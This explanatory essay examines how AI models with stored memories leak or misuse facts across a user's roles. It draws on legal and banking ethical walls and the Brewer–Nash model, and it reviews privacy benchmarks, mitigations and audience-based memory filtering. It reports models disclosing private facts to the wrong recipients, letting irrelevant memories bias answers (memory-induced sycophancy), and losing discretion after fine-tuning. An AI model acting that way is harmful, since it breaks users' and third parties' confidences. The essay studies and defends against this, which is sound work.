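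That difference could come from expertise, since a bank that lends to carmakers probably understands carmakers. The researchers therefore focused on unscheduled events, such as profit warnings and mergers, which are hard even for experts to foresee. A bank trading at random would get the direction right both before and after the news 25% of the time. Across all events, the banks managed 25.7%. A lending relationship raised the chance by 6.2 percentage points for unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%. The banks started building these positions up to four weeks before the news and reversed them afterwards. The extra profit from trading in borrowers' shares was about €400,000 per quarter for each lending relationship, and a stricter comparison within the same pairs of bank and company doubled that estimate.

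Two other results make expertise an unlikely explanation. The banks showed no significant advantage before the lending began or after it ended, though knowledge of an industry would not disappear when a loan ended. In events such as mergers between a borrower and a company to which the bank did not lend, the bank was also about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction. It showed no such skill with the same shares around events that did not involve its borrower.

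How the information reached the traders is less certain. Somebody may have told them directly. Haselmann and colleagues also found evidence consistent with a route through risk management. Regulators require this department to gather information from the whole bank, so it "sits above the wall". Suppose the traders have bet on a fall in a company's shares, and the lending department learns that good news is coming. Risk managers must not pass on the news, but they may have to reduce the size of the bet they allow. A trader can then draw conclusions from the new limit.

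The study is a working paper, and the researchers could not observe messages between departments or tell how much more information would leak without walls, which might stop most leaks. But the banks had compliance staff, legal penalties and separate departments, and information worth a great deal of money still seems to have got through. The researchers could detect the leak only by comparing thousands of trades with those the same banks made without inside information, and anyone who wants to detect influence in an assistant's answers will need a similar comparison.

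### The Brewer–Nash model

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash turned the ethical wall into rules that a computer can enforce. Their model groups all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. Two rival airlines would share a class, while a bakery would be in another.

What a person may read depends on what that person has read before. Maya may open a file f only if the following holds for every file g that she has already opened:

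company(f) = company(g) or class(f) ≠ class(g)

At first, an adviser may open any company's files. Once she opens one company's files, she can no longer open those of its rivals, so her own choices determine which files are closed to her. Three rival companies therefore need at least three advisers.

The model also lets Maya write to a file only if she may read it and has read no files from any other company. The rule exempts sanitised information, which is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns.

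Suppose Maya's firm advises two rival hauliers, Alder Freight and Birch Freight, and an unrelated dental practice, Cedar Dental. Maya and her colleague Tom have not yet opened any files.

| Step | Request | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya reads Alder's accounts | Yes | She has read nothing else |
| 2 | Maya reads Birch's accounts | No | Birch competes with Alder |
| 3 | Maya reads Cedar's accounts | Yes | Cedar is in a different conflict class |
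| 4 | Tom reads Birch's accounts and then Cedar's | Yes | Birch and Cedar do not compete |
| 5 | Maya writes a note in Cedar's file | No | She has read Alder's accounts |

Cedar has no interest in haulage, but the refusal in step 5 stops Alder's information from reaching Birch through Cedar's file. If Maya could write in that file, she might mention the prices that Alder plans to charge. Tom could read the note there and use it to advise Birch, and neither of them would have broken the rule on reading. But the refusal also means that Maya, having read the files of two companies, can no longer write in either, which would make ordinary accountancy almost impossible.

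To apply the model to an AI assistant, a designer has to decide which reading history counts. If one history covers all of the assistant's conversations, a single conversation about Alder would stop the assistant from ever helping with Birch. The designer could instead give each conversation its own history. The language model inside the assistant is stateless, so a new conversation can begin with an empty history, which a human adviser can't regain after reading a client's files.

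Information is then most likely to leak when the assistant saves memories, because saving is a form of writing. An assistant that has read about both Alder and Cedar in one conversation could store a note that puts Alder's prices into Cedar's memories. A running summary like ChatGPT's is worse, because it mixes facts from many chats by design, which Brewer and Nash's rule on writing would forbid.

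### A firm or a single mind

An ethical wall keeps information from passing between people, so it cannot help when one person knows both clients' secrets. The Mondaq essay discusses an adviser in this position, whom the courts expect, in effect, to "erect a Chinese wall in his own mind". A lawyer who has acted for a man may know the extent of his insurance cover. If the lawyer now advises someone who is suing the man, it is hard to see how the lawyer could forget the figure while discussing how much to ask for. In *Kelly v Cooper*, the seller asked his agent whether Perot would raise his offer, and the agent could not answer fully without using the neighbour's secret.

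In another case in the essay, *Omega Trust v Wright Son and Pepper*, a lender's solicitors knew from earlier work that the loan's guarantor had trouble paying his bills. The judge decided that they did not have to tell the lender, but that, given what they knew, they had been negligent in not checking whether the guarantor was facing bankruptcy. So the solicitors had to keep the fact secret and still act on it. The essay argues that the judge was wrong, because an adviser who uses a confidence against the person who shared it has not respected it.

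An AI model with facts from two roles in its context is in much the same position as those solicitors. Any separation then depends on discretion, because the model receives every memory and has to use only the appropriate ones. A designer can instruct it not to mention Maya's pregnancy, but it still plans her spring from text that includes the pregnancy. If this were the only way to build an assistant, the comparison with a single person would be right, and the courts' experience would give little reason to trust the separation.

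But a designer can also use exclusion, which keeps a memory out of the model's context so that the model never reads it. An assistant built this way is like a firm that assigns a new member of staff to every conversation. In some respects it could be better than any real firm. KPMG's staff could swear that they had no confidential information, but people are poor judges of what they know. An article on expert witnesses from JS Publications notes that a person may not be conscious of such knowledge until something in later work brings it back. A model cannot recall a stored fact that is missing from its context. The application can also keep an exact copy of everything the model read, so a dispute about a leak would not have to be settled by sworn statements, and it would be much easier to prove how a secret got out, which was the difficulty Lord Hope raised.

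An assistant's wall could also be in place from the first conversation, as Lord Millett wanted, and there would be no risk of staff talking in the canteen. Mr Justice Laddie required separate buildings because he could not wipe three people's memories. For an assistant, the part of his order that dealt with computers could be almost enough by itself.

By contrast, the typical assistant has one memory store for all its roles, and perhaps one summary, like a firm whose departments all share a filing cabinet. Exclusion also fails if facts from different roles are already mixed, for example because the assistant saved a mention of Maya's pregnancy with its memories of her work.

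One company also runs the whole service, and some part of its software has to decide which memories each conversation may use. To do that well, it may need to read memories from every role, which puts it above the wall, like the risk managers in a bank. Its decisions can also reveal information. Suppose Maya's brother reads a reply in which the assistant declines to discuss one of his customers but comments freely on the others. He can infer that the assistant has confidential information about that customer, much as a trader can infer from a restricted list that the bank has confidential information about a company. A safer reply would treat every customer alike, and the model could easily write one if it had never received the client's memories.

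An AI assistant can keep information separate between conversations, much as a firm does between employees, if its designers keep its memories apart both when it saves them and when it retrieves them. Within a single conversation, the assistant is more like one person, because everything in the model's context can affect the answer.

No design can separate what Maya knows in one role from what she knows in another. A firm with a good wall can truthfully tell a client that their adviser knew nothing of the other side's secrets. Maya could not say the same of herself, because she knows about the insolvency in every conversation. If the assistant comments on her brother's business plan without access to her client's affairs, the secret does not shape its comments. If she then adds a line about asking this one customer to pay in advance, she has broken her professional duty herself. The barrier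 is still useful because it gives her untainted comments to pass on, which she could hardly write on her own.

### Roles that do not compete

Ethical walls exist because clients have opposed interests, but the interests in Maya's roles seldom conflict. Her family, for example, does not compete with her employer. If a designer used the Brewer–Nash model and put her family and employer in separate conflict classes, the assistant could read about her pregnancy while drafting the email to her team. If the designer put them in the same class, the assistant could not help with her job at all in a conversation that had touched on her family. The model's rule on writing would stop the email, but it would also stop a plan of client visits that allowed for her drowsiness, because that plan also draws on two roles.

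Conflict classes suit the insolvency because the interests of Maya's client and her brother are opposed. A conversation about her brother's business should have no access to memories about the client, whatever he or Maya asks. Conflict classes suit the planned closure of her team less well. The closure would need a barrier if she were negotiating with a company that wanted to hire her colleagues, but it does not compete with family meals or client accounts. Her pregnancy, her medicine and her liking for short answers involve no competing interests, so contextual integrity is a better guide for those facts.

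Consent is also much easier to get for Maya's own facts than in a firm. KPMG could have asked Prince Jefri to agree to its new work, but the request would have warned him that the agency was looking for the money. The assistant can ask Maya, in a chat that only she reads, whether her team may know about the pregnancy. The question reveals nothing, because the secret is hers. Her consent would not cover the insolvency, which is the client's secret.

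## How well models keep roles apart when they can see every memory

Many assistants rely on the model to leave out memories that don't belong in an answer. A model might learn to do this, since people can keep secrets, though courts distrust an adviser who has to keep two clients' secrets apart. Researchers test how well models do it by giving a model a list of memories and a task, then counting how often the wrong memories affect the output.

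Most of the evidence about stored memories comes from two benchmarks. CIMemories tests messages that a model writes to other people, like Maya's email to her team. PersistBench tests answers that only the user reads, like the remarks about divorce that annoyed Del Rosario.

### Messages to other people

Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories at Meta in 2025, using profiles of ten invented people. Each profile has an average of 147 facts on nine subjects, such as health and finance. Most of the facts relate to three events in the person's life, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity. The model writes to about 46 recipients on the person's behalf, including a landlord, a loan officer and the intake desk of an emergency room.

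GPT-5 labeled each fact ten times from each of the benchmark's three points of view on privacy, and the researchers kept only the unanimous labels. An average task had about 7 facts that the message needed and 84 that it should withhold. The researchers did not score the other 56 or so, which had no agreed label.

They then put the whole profile into the model context, in the format that ChatGPT used in September 2025, and asked for the message. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which facts the message stated. The results use two measures. Violation@n is the share of a person's facts that the model revealed at least once to someone who should not have received them, when it wrote n versions of every message. For a user s:

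Violation@n(s) = average over a of [ maximum over t and i of R(yₜᵢ, a) ]

Here a is a fact that the model should withhold in at least one task, t is a task in which it should withhold that fact, and yₜᵢ is the i-th of n versions of the message for that task. R is 1 if the message reveals the fact and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum, a single message that reveals the fact counts as a violation, even if no other message does.

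Completeness is the share of the necessary facts that the messages included:

Completeness(s) = average over t of [ average over the facts a needed in t of R(yₜ, a) ]

A model that reveals nothing would score 0% on both measures, and one that repeats the whole profile would score 100% on both, so neither measure means much alone.

| Model | Released | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
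| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | December 2024 | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | May 2024 | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | April 2025 | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of the facts its messages needed. A model can leak less without becoming less useful, however. GPT-5 included almost the same share of the necessary facts as Qwen-3 32B but leaked about a third as many of the unnecessary ones.

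Some of the leaks had nothing to do with the subject of the message. One message to an emergency room described the patient's symptoms and added that his employer was withholding a $3,500 bonus. Another, to a landlord about the terms of a lease, mentioned that the state had suspended the tenant's nursing licence. Often, though, the model chose the right subject but said too much about it. Writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts that the office needed, but over five versions it also revealed 14% of those the office did not need. Maya's assistant has to make the same kind of distinction between her medicine and her pregnancy, which are both about health.

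The test's prompt told the models that the memories "should be considered" in writing the message, which made the test harsher by encouraging them to use irrelevant ones. The scoring was lenient, because DeepSeek-R1 counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. Maya's assistant would pass if it put all her client visits before April and didn't mention maternity leave, even though her colleagues might guess the reason.

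### How small risks add up

After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts where it should not have. After 40 tasks, the figure was 9.6%, or about 14 facts in a profile of 147. With five versions of each message, it was 25.1%, or about 37 facts.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If one message has a chance p of revealing a secret, the chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the messages are independent, the chance that n of them all keep the secret is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

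1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose Maya sends her team 40 emails before she announces her pregnancy, and each has a 2% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one email reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The table gives the same calculation for smaller risks and for more emails.

| Chance of a leak in one message | After 40 messages | After 200 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.25% | 10% | 39% |
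| 0.025% | 1% | 5% |

GPT-5's 9.6% over 40 tasks works out to an average risk of about 0.25% per fact per task, which is close to the middle row.

The formula assumes that every message carries the same independent risk. If an assistant always revealed the pregnancy in emails about scheduling and never in any others, rewriting the same email would never change whether it leaked. GPT-5's behaviour falls between these two extremes. If every fact had carried an equal and independent risk, writing five versions of each message would have raised the share of leaked facts from 9.6% to about 40%. It actually rose to 25.1%, which suggests that some facts leaked repeatedly while others rarely did. The increase was still large, and Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the model revealed different facts in response to identical prompts. Maya could therefore find no leak in one email and still not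 know whether the next would be safe.

The risk also grows as the assistant stores more memories. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added facts that should be left out of the message. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same. An assistant used for years therefore has more information it could wrongly reveal and more chances to reveal it.

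### Answers that only the user reads

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested 18 models released between May 2024 and December 2025. Each of its 200 leakage samples combines a question with 4 to 16 memories, some of them from other areas of the user's life. The paper defines cross-domain leakage as an answer that memories from another subject influence inappropriately, although they are irrelevant to the question. This includes disclosure and any other influence visible in the answer. A judge model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

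The median model failed on 53% of the samples. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering. The table shows eight of the 18 models.

| Model | Released | Leakage in at least one of three runs | Leakage in a single run | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.0% | 7.0% | 53% |
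| Llama-3.3 70B | December 2024 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18.0% | 6.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40.0% | 24.0% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 59.5% | 33.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 86.0% | 55.0% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 91.0% | 76.0% | 12% |

The last column comes from a control that checks whether models avoid leakage by ignoring their memories. It uses 100 additional samples in which a good answer depends on those memories. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B missed some or all of the relevant memories in more than half of these samples, so their low leakage is probably due partly to ignoring memories. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always used a helpful memory, but it leaked more than four times as often as GPT-5.2. It might therefore be more likely than GPT-5.2 to warn Maya about the drive, but also more likely to bring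 up her pregnancy when she asks about something else. Across all 18 models, leaking memories and missing relevant ones were only weakly related, which again suggests that a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

Leaks commonly occurred when a phrase in the question matched one in a memory, when a broad theme connected two unrelated subjects, or when the model applied the user's characteristics to somebody else. For example, if Maya asked why a colleague seemed tired, the assistant might suggest that the colleague was pregnant because Maya is.

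Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether remembered opinions distort answers to factual questions, a failure they call memory-induced sycophancy. The median failure rate was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 almost never brought up an irrelevant fact but still failed on 59% of these samples, which suggests that memories may influence a model's answers even when it doesn't mention them. When the researchers removed the memories for five of the models, the average failure rate fell to around 30%, so most of the failures came from memory.

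### Why these are not everyday rates

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for samples that would make models fail, so their results don't imply that half of an ordinary user's questions lead to a leak. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sets of memories and questions. A search program tried them on three models, then produced more variations of those the models handled worst. The researchers tested the resulting 875 candidates on three other models and removed near-duplicates, which left 251. People then checked these for realism, and 200 went into the benchmark. Five models leaked about 15 percentage points more often on the surviving samples than on samples from the full set.

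The scoring raises the rates further, because a sample counts as a failure if any of three runs fails. The median model leaked on 28% of the samples in a single run, compared with 53% across three. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 6.5% in one run to 18% in three, almost exactly what the accumulation formula predicts for three independent attempts.

The judge also made mistakes. When a person scored 52 of the same answers, they agreed with only 68% of the failures the judge flagged. GPT-5.2's 4% is only eight samples, so a few wrong decisions could change it considerably. Its first place is more certain, because six people who compared answers from eight of the models also ranked it first.

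In one check, the researchers replaced the memories in 50 samples from each test with others chosen at random from elsewhere in the benchmark. Leakage rates, which had ranged from 4% to 59.5% across the models tested, fell to between 2% and 20%. The lower figures may be more typical of everyday use, because most of what an assistant remembers has no special connection to the question it is answering. But a real memory store can hold hundreds of facts instead of 16, and the experiment does not show how much the additional facts would increase leakage.

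### Subjects instead of roles

Neither benchmark directly measures leakage between roles. PersistBench assigns memories and questions to nine subjects, such as health, finance and work. Maya's client's insolvency and her brother's business plan both concern business, so the benchmark would not count using one to advise on the other as cross-domain leakage. The warning about her medicine does cross subjects, from health to work, but the researchers make an exception for memories that are relevant to the question.

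CIMemories comes closer to testing role separation, because its labels depend on the task and the recipient. For example, it may be appropriate to share a fact with a doctor but not with a landlord. Its memories usually omit the condition under which the user shared a fact, which contextual integrity calls the transmission principle. Maya's assistant needs to know that only her husband has heard about the pregnancy and that her client told her about the insolvency in confidence. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still break a professional confidence, because the tests contain few such confidences.

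### Telling the model to be careful

The simplest way to make a model more discreet is to instruct it to be. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 three instructions, the strictest of which told it to put privacy first and include only the absolute minimum. Stricter wording reduced privacy violations but also made the responses less complete. The model mostly said less about everything and did not get better at choosing what to say.

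Pulipaka and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrote the instructions in response to a model's mistakes. The final instructions tell the model to classify its memories as directly relevant, contextually relevant or irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. Averaged over five models, these instructions balanced leakage and usefulness better than telling the model to ignore its memories.

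The improvement did not carry over to a different set of models. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (August 2026), Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues tried the same instructions on seven models released between December 2024 and early 2026. With the standard prompt, these models leaked on an average of 56.2% of PersistBench's samples. With the optimised instructions, the average was still 56.2%, because some models improved and others got worse. An instruction to ignore memories unless necessary halved the rate to 28.1%, but the models missed helpful memories in 31.6% of cases instead of 23.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most. Its leakage fell from 64% to 4%, but it went from using every helpful memory to missing some or all of them in 47% of the samples.

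Instructions can also increase leakage. When the prompt told the seven models to use their memories actively, average leakage rose to about 74%. A company might write such a prompt to make its assistant feel personal.

Hannoon and colleagues focused mainly on the layout of the memories, which assistants often receive as one long list. They had a model sort each list under headings such as health, finance and housing, and let it add up to two headings of its own. The answering model still saw every memory, with its text unchanged.

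With these flexible headings, average leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points, or about 16% of the original rate. (The figure appears in the paper as "8.8%", but the results show that it is in percentage points.) Leakage fell the most for DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, from 69% to 55%. The models also missed slightly fewer helpful memories, so the headings had no obvious drawback, unlike a strict instruction. A fixed set of headings reduced leakage by only 5.7 points, and adding subheadings reduced it by 4.2. Sycophancy hardly changed under any of the layouts.

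The method worked best when each memory clearly belonged to one subject. Maya's case is harder, because her pregnancy and her medicine would both appear under health. Headings that record who already knows a fact might help more, but the researchers grouped memories only by subject. They chose not to use CIMemories, partly because its memories can depend on one another. One profile includes the line "She began weekly therapy sessions", and only earlier memories show that "she" is the user's girlfriend. They also report that the public version lacks many labels, which makes the original results hard to reproduce.

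### Training a model to be discreet

A developer can also train discretion into the model's weights. *It Takes Two* (2026), a May paper from the Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, starts with a definition of perfect discretion. Let A be the facts that the model may use in a task T, and D the facts that it may not. The model is perfectly discreet if it completes the task and:

P(answer | A, D, T) = P(answer | A, T)

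This condition means that the forbidden facts make no difference to the probability of any answer, so it rules out influence as well as disclosure. A researcher can test for influence that no reader could see by running the same model with and without the forbidden facts and comparing the probabilities, much as Haselmann and colleagues compared banks' trades with and without inside information.

Training a model directly towards this equation turned out to be a poor method. The model revealed less, but it also left out more of what the task needed. The researchers' alternative, SELFCI, has the model act as its own teacher. For each fact in a training example, the model receives the correct decision and writes an explanation of why it should share or withhold the fact. One copy of the model then reads the reasons for sharing, and another reads the reasons for withholding. Training adjusts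 the student's probabilities for each next word so as to minimise:

λ · D(student ‖ sharing teacher) + (1 − λ) · D(student ‖ withholding teacher)

Here D(· ‖ ·) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ is normally 0.5, which gives the two teachers equal weight. The optimal student multiplies the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its teacher's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one. If either teacher gives a word a very low probability, the student's probability for that word is therefore also low. Suppose the next word in Maya's email could be "maternity" or "holiday", and the sharing teacher gives "maternity" a 40% chance while the withholding teacher gives it 1%. The student's target is about 8%, compared with about 20% for a simple average.

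The researchers trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards and date from 2024 and 2025. On CIMemories, Qwen3-4B before this training had revealed about 26% of the facts inappropriately after 48 tasks, with five versions of each message. The trained model stayed below 5%, though this figure doesn't show whether its messages were still useful. On the researchers' own test, the trained model withheld everything it should in 85% of cases, up from 58%, and included everything it needed in 64%, down slightly from 66%.

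Training helped much less when the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark for agents, the same model's leakage rate fell only from 57% to 47%. The training examples were also synthetic and had a clear label for every fact, which Maya's disputed cases lack. Still, the CIMemories result is the largest improvement in discretion in any of these studies without an obvious loss of usefulness.

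### How harmless training can undo it

A model that learned discretion in training can also lose it with further training. Companies often fine-tune a model, training it a little more on examples of a particular job, such as customer support. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) showed in *Privacy Collapse* that this can damage a model's discretion even when the examples contain no privacy violations.

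The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally helpful replies. In one, the assistant asked permission before looking at emails or files from elsewhere. In the other, it decided for itself what was relevant and used it. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to GPT-4.1 (April 2025), training one copy of each on the first kind of reply and another on the second.

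The copies that had learned to ask permission barely changed. Those that had learned to take information without asking became much less discreet, even in situations unrelated to offices. Their accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by an average of 70% relative to its original level. The drop was only about 15% on CIMemories, which involves stored memories.

Real training data had a milder effect. Two models lost 20% to 24% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens after training on conversations in which one person comforts another, and they lost 17% to 19% after training on customer-support conversations. Even code that prints its internal variables for debugging had a similar effect, while school mathematics problems had almost none. Goel and colleagues suggest that models learn a general habit from the harmful examples of treating any available information as free to use.

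The models showed few other signs of damage. Those trained on comforting and customer-support conversations did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and of handling harmful requests, so a company that ran only the usual checks would not have noticed the problem. Maya would probably never hear that her assistant had become slightly warmer and less discreet. The problem is partly preventable. When the researchers removed the 10% of training examples that pushed the model furthest from discretion, GPT-4o mini's loss after the comforting conversations shrank from 24% to 15%. But a provider would first have to test for the problem, and test again whenever it changed the model.

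### Would a better model be enough?

GPT-5.2's results support some optimism. It leaked in 1.5% of single runs on samples that researchers had selected because other models failed them. Ordinary questions would presumably be easier. SELFCI made even a small model leak far less. If developers work more on this skill, the remaining leaks in private chats might become rare enough for most people to ignore. Suppose Maya asks one question a week that is as difficult as those in PersistBench. At a 1.5% leak rate, she would have about a 54% chance of seeing at least one misplaced remark in a year. That would be irritating, but not a good reason to give up the assistant's memory.

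Newer models are not reliably better. Gemini 3 Pro came out a year and a half after GPT-4o and leaked more than four times as often on PersistBench, although it was also much better at using helpful memories. A model's performance on one kind of task is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B leaked at similar rates on PersistBench (13% and 17.5%), but Llama revealed three times as many facts as GPT-4o on CIMemories. GPT-5.2's discretion in a private chat is therefore weak evidence that it would be discreet when writing emails.

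*AgentCIScope* (October 2026) is a more recent benchmark that tests agents. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, leaked private information in 36.9% of cases when it ran in an agent program called OpenClaw, and in 45.0% when it ran in OpenAI's own framework. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, leaked in 32.5% of cases in Anthropic's Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw. With repeated runs, all four rates rose to between 46% and 58%. Both models were among those that leaked less often in the test. Agents face different tasks from chatbots, so these rates can't be compared with GPT-5.2's 4%, but they do show that the most capable models of 2026 still leak and that the same model's leak rate can vary with the software around it.

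How much a small leakage rate matters depends on what leaks and to whom. Maya can tell the assistant to stop if it mentions her pregnancy to her at the wrong moment, but she can't take the news back once it reaches her team. For the chance of a leak to her team to stay below 1% over 40 emails, the risk in each email would have to be no more than about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Reading every email before she sends it would help, but she might not do that when she's in a hurry, as she was last time.

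Benchmarks of this size could not confirm that a model was that reliable. If a model passed all 200 of PersistBench's leakage samples, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Researchers would need about 12,000 samples without a failure to establish a rate below 0.025% with the same confidence. One disclosure of the client's insolvency could end Maya's career, and the client never agreed to the risk, so a low failure rate on a benchmark is not enough reason to let the model read that fact while it helps her brother.

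## Keeping a memory out of the model's view

Exclusion keeps a forbidden fact out of the model context, so the fact cannot influence the answer. The application labels each fact it stores with where the fact came from and who may see it. Before each answer, it compares the labels with the current conversation and adds only the facts that pass. It must also work out a label for anything new the assistant saves, or a restricted fact could come back later under a looser label.

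### What an unmentioned memory can reveal

Memories need to be kept out of a model's view because the model can't reliably obey an instruction to keep quiet about them. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether a memory leaves traces in messages that never mention it. They took 15 memories from one of the invented people in the CIMemories benchmark and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of them each time it wrote one of the benchmark's messages. They then trained a small language model to guess, from the message alone, whether a particular memory had been in the context. For comparison, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to look for memories that the message repeated.

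The trained model flagged a memory in about 64% of the messages written with it and 32% of those written without it, a difference of 32 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was only 6 points. The trained model also guessed much more readily, but when the researchers made it as cautious as DeepSeek-R1, it still detected 14% of the memories, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-R1. One message explained to a performance review committee why a person's productivity had changed. The trained model detected the memory that the person had read two books about adoption, although the message did not mention them.

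The experiment shows that memories influence ordinary messages in ways that a reader would miss, as would a benchmark like CIMemories, which counts only stated facts. However, this evidence comes from one profile and one model, and the messages stated some of the memories that the trained model detected. Maya's colleagues are also not going to train a classifier on her emails, and they would learn little about her from one that raises so many false alarms.

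Firmer instructions can make the problem worse. In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave models a two-digit number to protect and asked them for harmless things, such as a list of other numbers. They then trained a program to guess the secret digits from the answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only a one-line instruction to protect the number, the program got about 5% of the digits right, no better than chance. When the model had a long, formal policy against revealing the number in any form, the program got 64% right. The researchers attribute this to the model avoiding the protected number so consistently that its absence reveals it. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

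The effect depends on the model having a specific value to avoid, and most of Maya's secrets are not numbers. Nobody has shown that a stern warning about her pregnancy would backfire in the same way. Still, stronger warnings in the prompt don't reliably remove a memory's influence.

### Filtering by relevance

The simplest filter uses the similarity scores by which memory systems already rank their entries. If e(m) and e(q) are the embeddings of a memory m and a question q, the score is:

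similarity(m, q) = e(m) · e(q) / (‖e(m)‖ × ‖e(q)‖)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The application adds only the entries that score above a threshold, instead of taking the top few.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried this on PersistBench, and Hannoon and colleagues later did the same with a different set of models. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a filter in which a separate language model chose the memories.

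| Filter | Leakage | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold raised from 0 to 60% (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.50 (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 24.4% | 23.3% → 71.3% |
| A language model chooses (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |

At the 60% threshold, the assistant leaked nothing because it had almost no memory left. The same threshold cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%, presumably for the same reason. Similarity is a poor guide to usefulness because a helpful memory may share little with the question. For example, a strict threshold could easily drop "My new medicine makes me drowsy" when the user asks, "Plan my client visits for the next six months."

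A language model used as the filter can recognise that drowsiness matters on a long drive, which may be why it removed fewer helpful memories. But it let through more than half of the leakage and left sycophancy almost unchanged. This approach only moves the problem to the filter, where one model still has to read every memory and judge which ones are appropriate.

Even a perfect relevance filter would fail Maya, because a secret can be relevant and still inappropriate to use. Her client's insolvency, for example, would be very useful in assessing her brother's business plan, but it is confidential.

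### Checking who is present

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a filter based on people. Liu, an independent researcher, designed it for an assistant that takes part in its owner's conversations with others, for example by email or in a team chat. Each stored fact F has an audience, Aud(F), made up of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The owner belongs to every audience. V(C) is the set of people who can see the current conversation C. The fact may enter the model context only if:

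V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the first set also belongs to the second, so everyone who can see the conversation must have been in the fact's original audience. The application takes the names from the messaging system's records and ignores any statement in the text about who may see it. A client therefore can't change the label by writing "share this with everyone".

The rule lets facts move only from larger audiences to smaller ones, which Liu calls one-way confinement. F can enter C only if everyone in V(C) belongs to Aud(F). A fact from a group can therefore enter a private chat between some of its members, but a fact from a private chat cannot enter a group that includes anyone new.

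When the application cannot tell who is present in a conversation, the rule fails closed by setting V(C) to U, the set of all possible participants. U ⊆ Aud(F) is then true only when Aud(F) is also U, so the rule withholds every fact that isn't public.

Suppose that Maya's husband was in the chat when she mentioned her pregnancy, and that two directors of the client told her about the insolvency in a group conversation that included the assistant. She mentioned her medicine and the closure of her team when she was alone, and she has made her preference for short answers public. The rule gives these results:

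| Fact | Audience | Maya alone | Maya and her husband | Maya and the two directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers short answers | Everyone | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| She is pregnant | Maya, her husband | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Her team will close | Maya | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded |
| The client is about to become insolvent | Maya, the two directors | Admitted | Excluded | Admitted |
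| Her medicine makes her drowsy | Maya | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded |

If the client's bookkeeper joined the group, the rule would exclude the insolvency there too, because the bookkeeper was not present when the directors mentioned it. The rule would exclude it even if the directors had since told the bookkeeper, because the label records only who was in the conversation. Liu accepts this overblocking because working out who knows what would mean interpreting the content of conversations, which could itself cause leaks.

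The rule can also hide that a secret exists. In Liu's system, a direct search for a fact returns the same "not found" response whether the fact is missing or the viewers are not allowed to see it.

### Zero leaks by construction

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, including some with unclear participants, planted memories and people trying to extract other people's facts. Liu counted the forbidden facts in the model context before any model was called and found none. In all 16 cases with unclear participants, the system fell back to public facts. The system also kept every fact the viewers were entitled to.

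Liu acknowledges that the system's design guarantees this result. A short piece of code compares two sets of names, and no prompt can change how it does so. The test therefore confirms that the software follows the rule, but provides little evidence of how a clever attacker would fare against a real product. The comparison system, which had no rule, included a forbidden fact in all 79 scenarios because Liu defined it that way.

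A short proof about the audience rule still gives better assurance than a benchmark of a model's discretion, which can only sample the model's behaviour. The proof covers every message, provided that the labels are right and the application checks every route by which a memory can reach the model.

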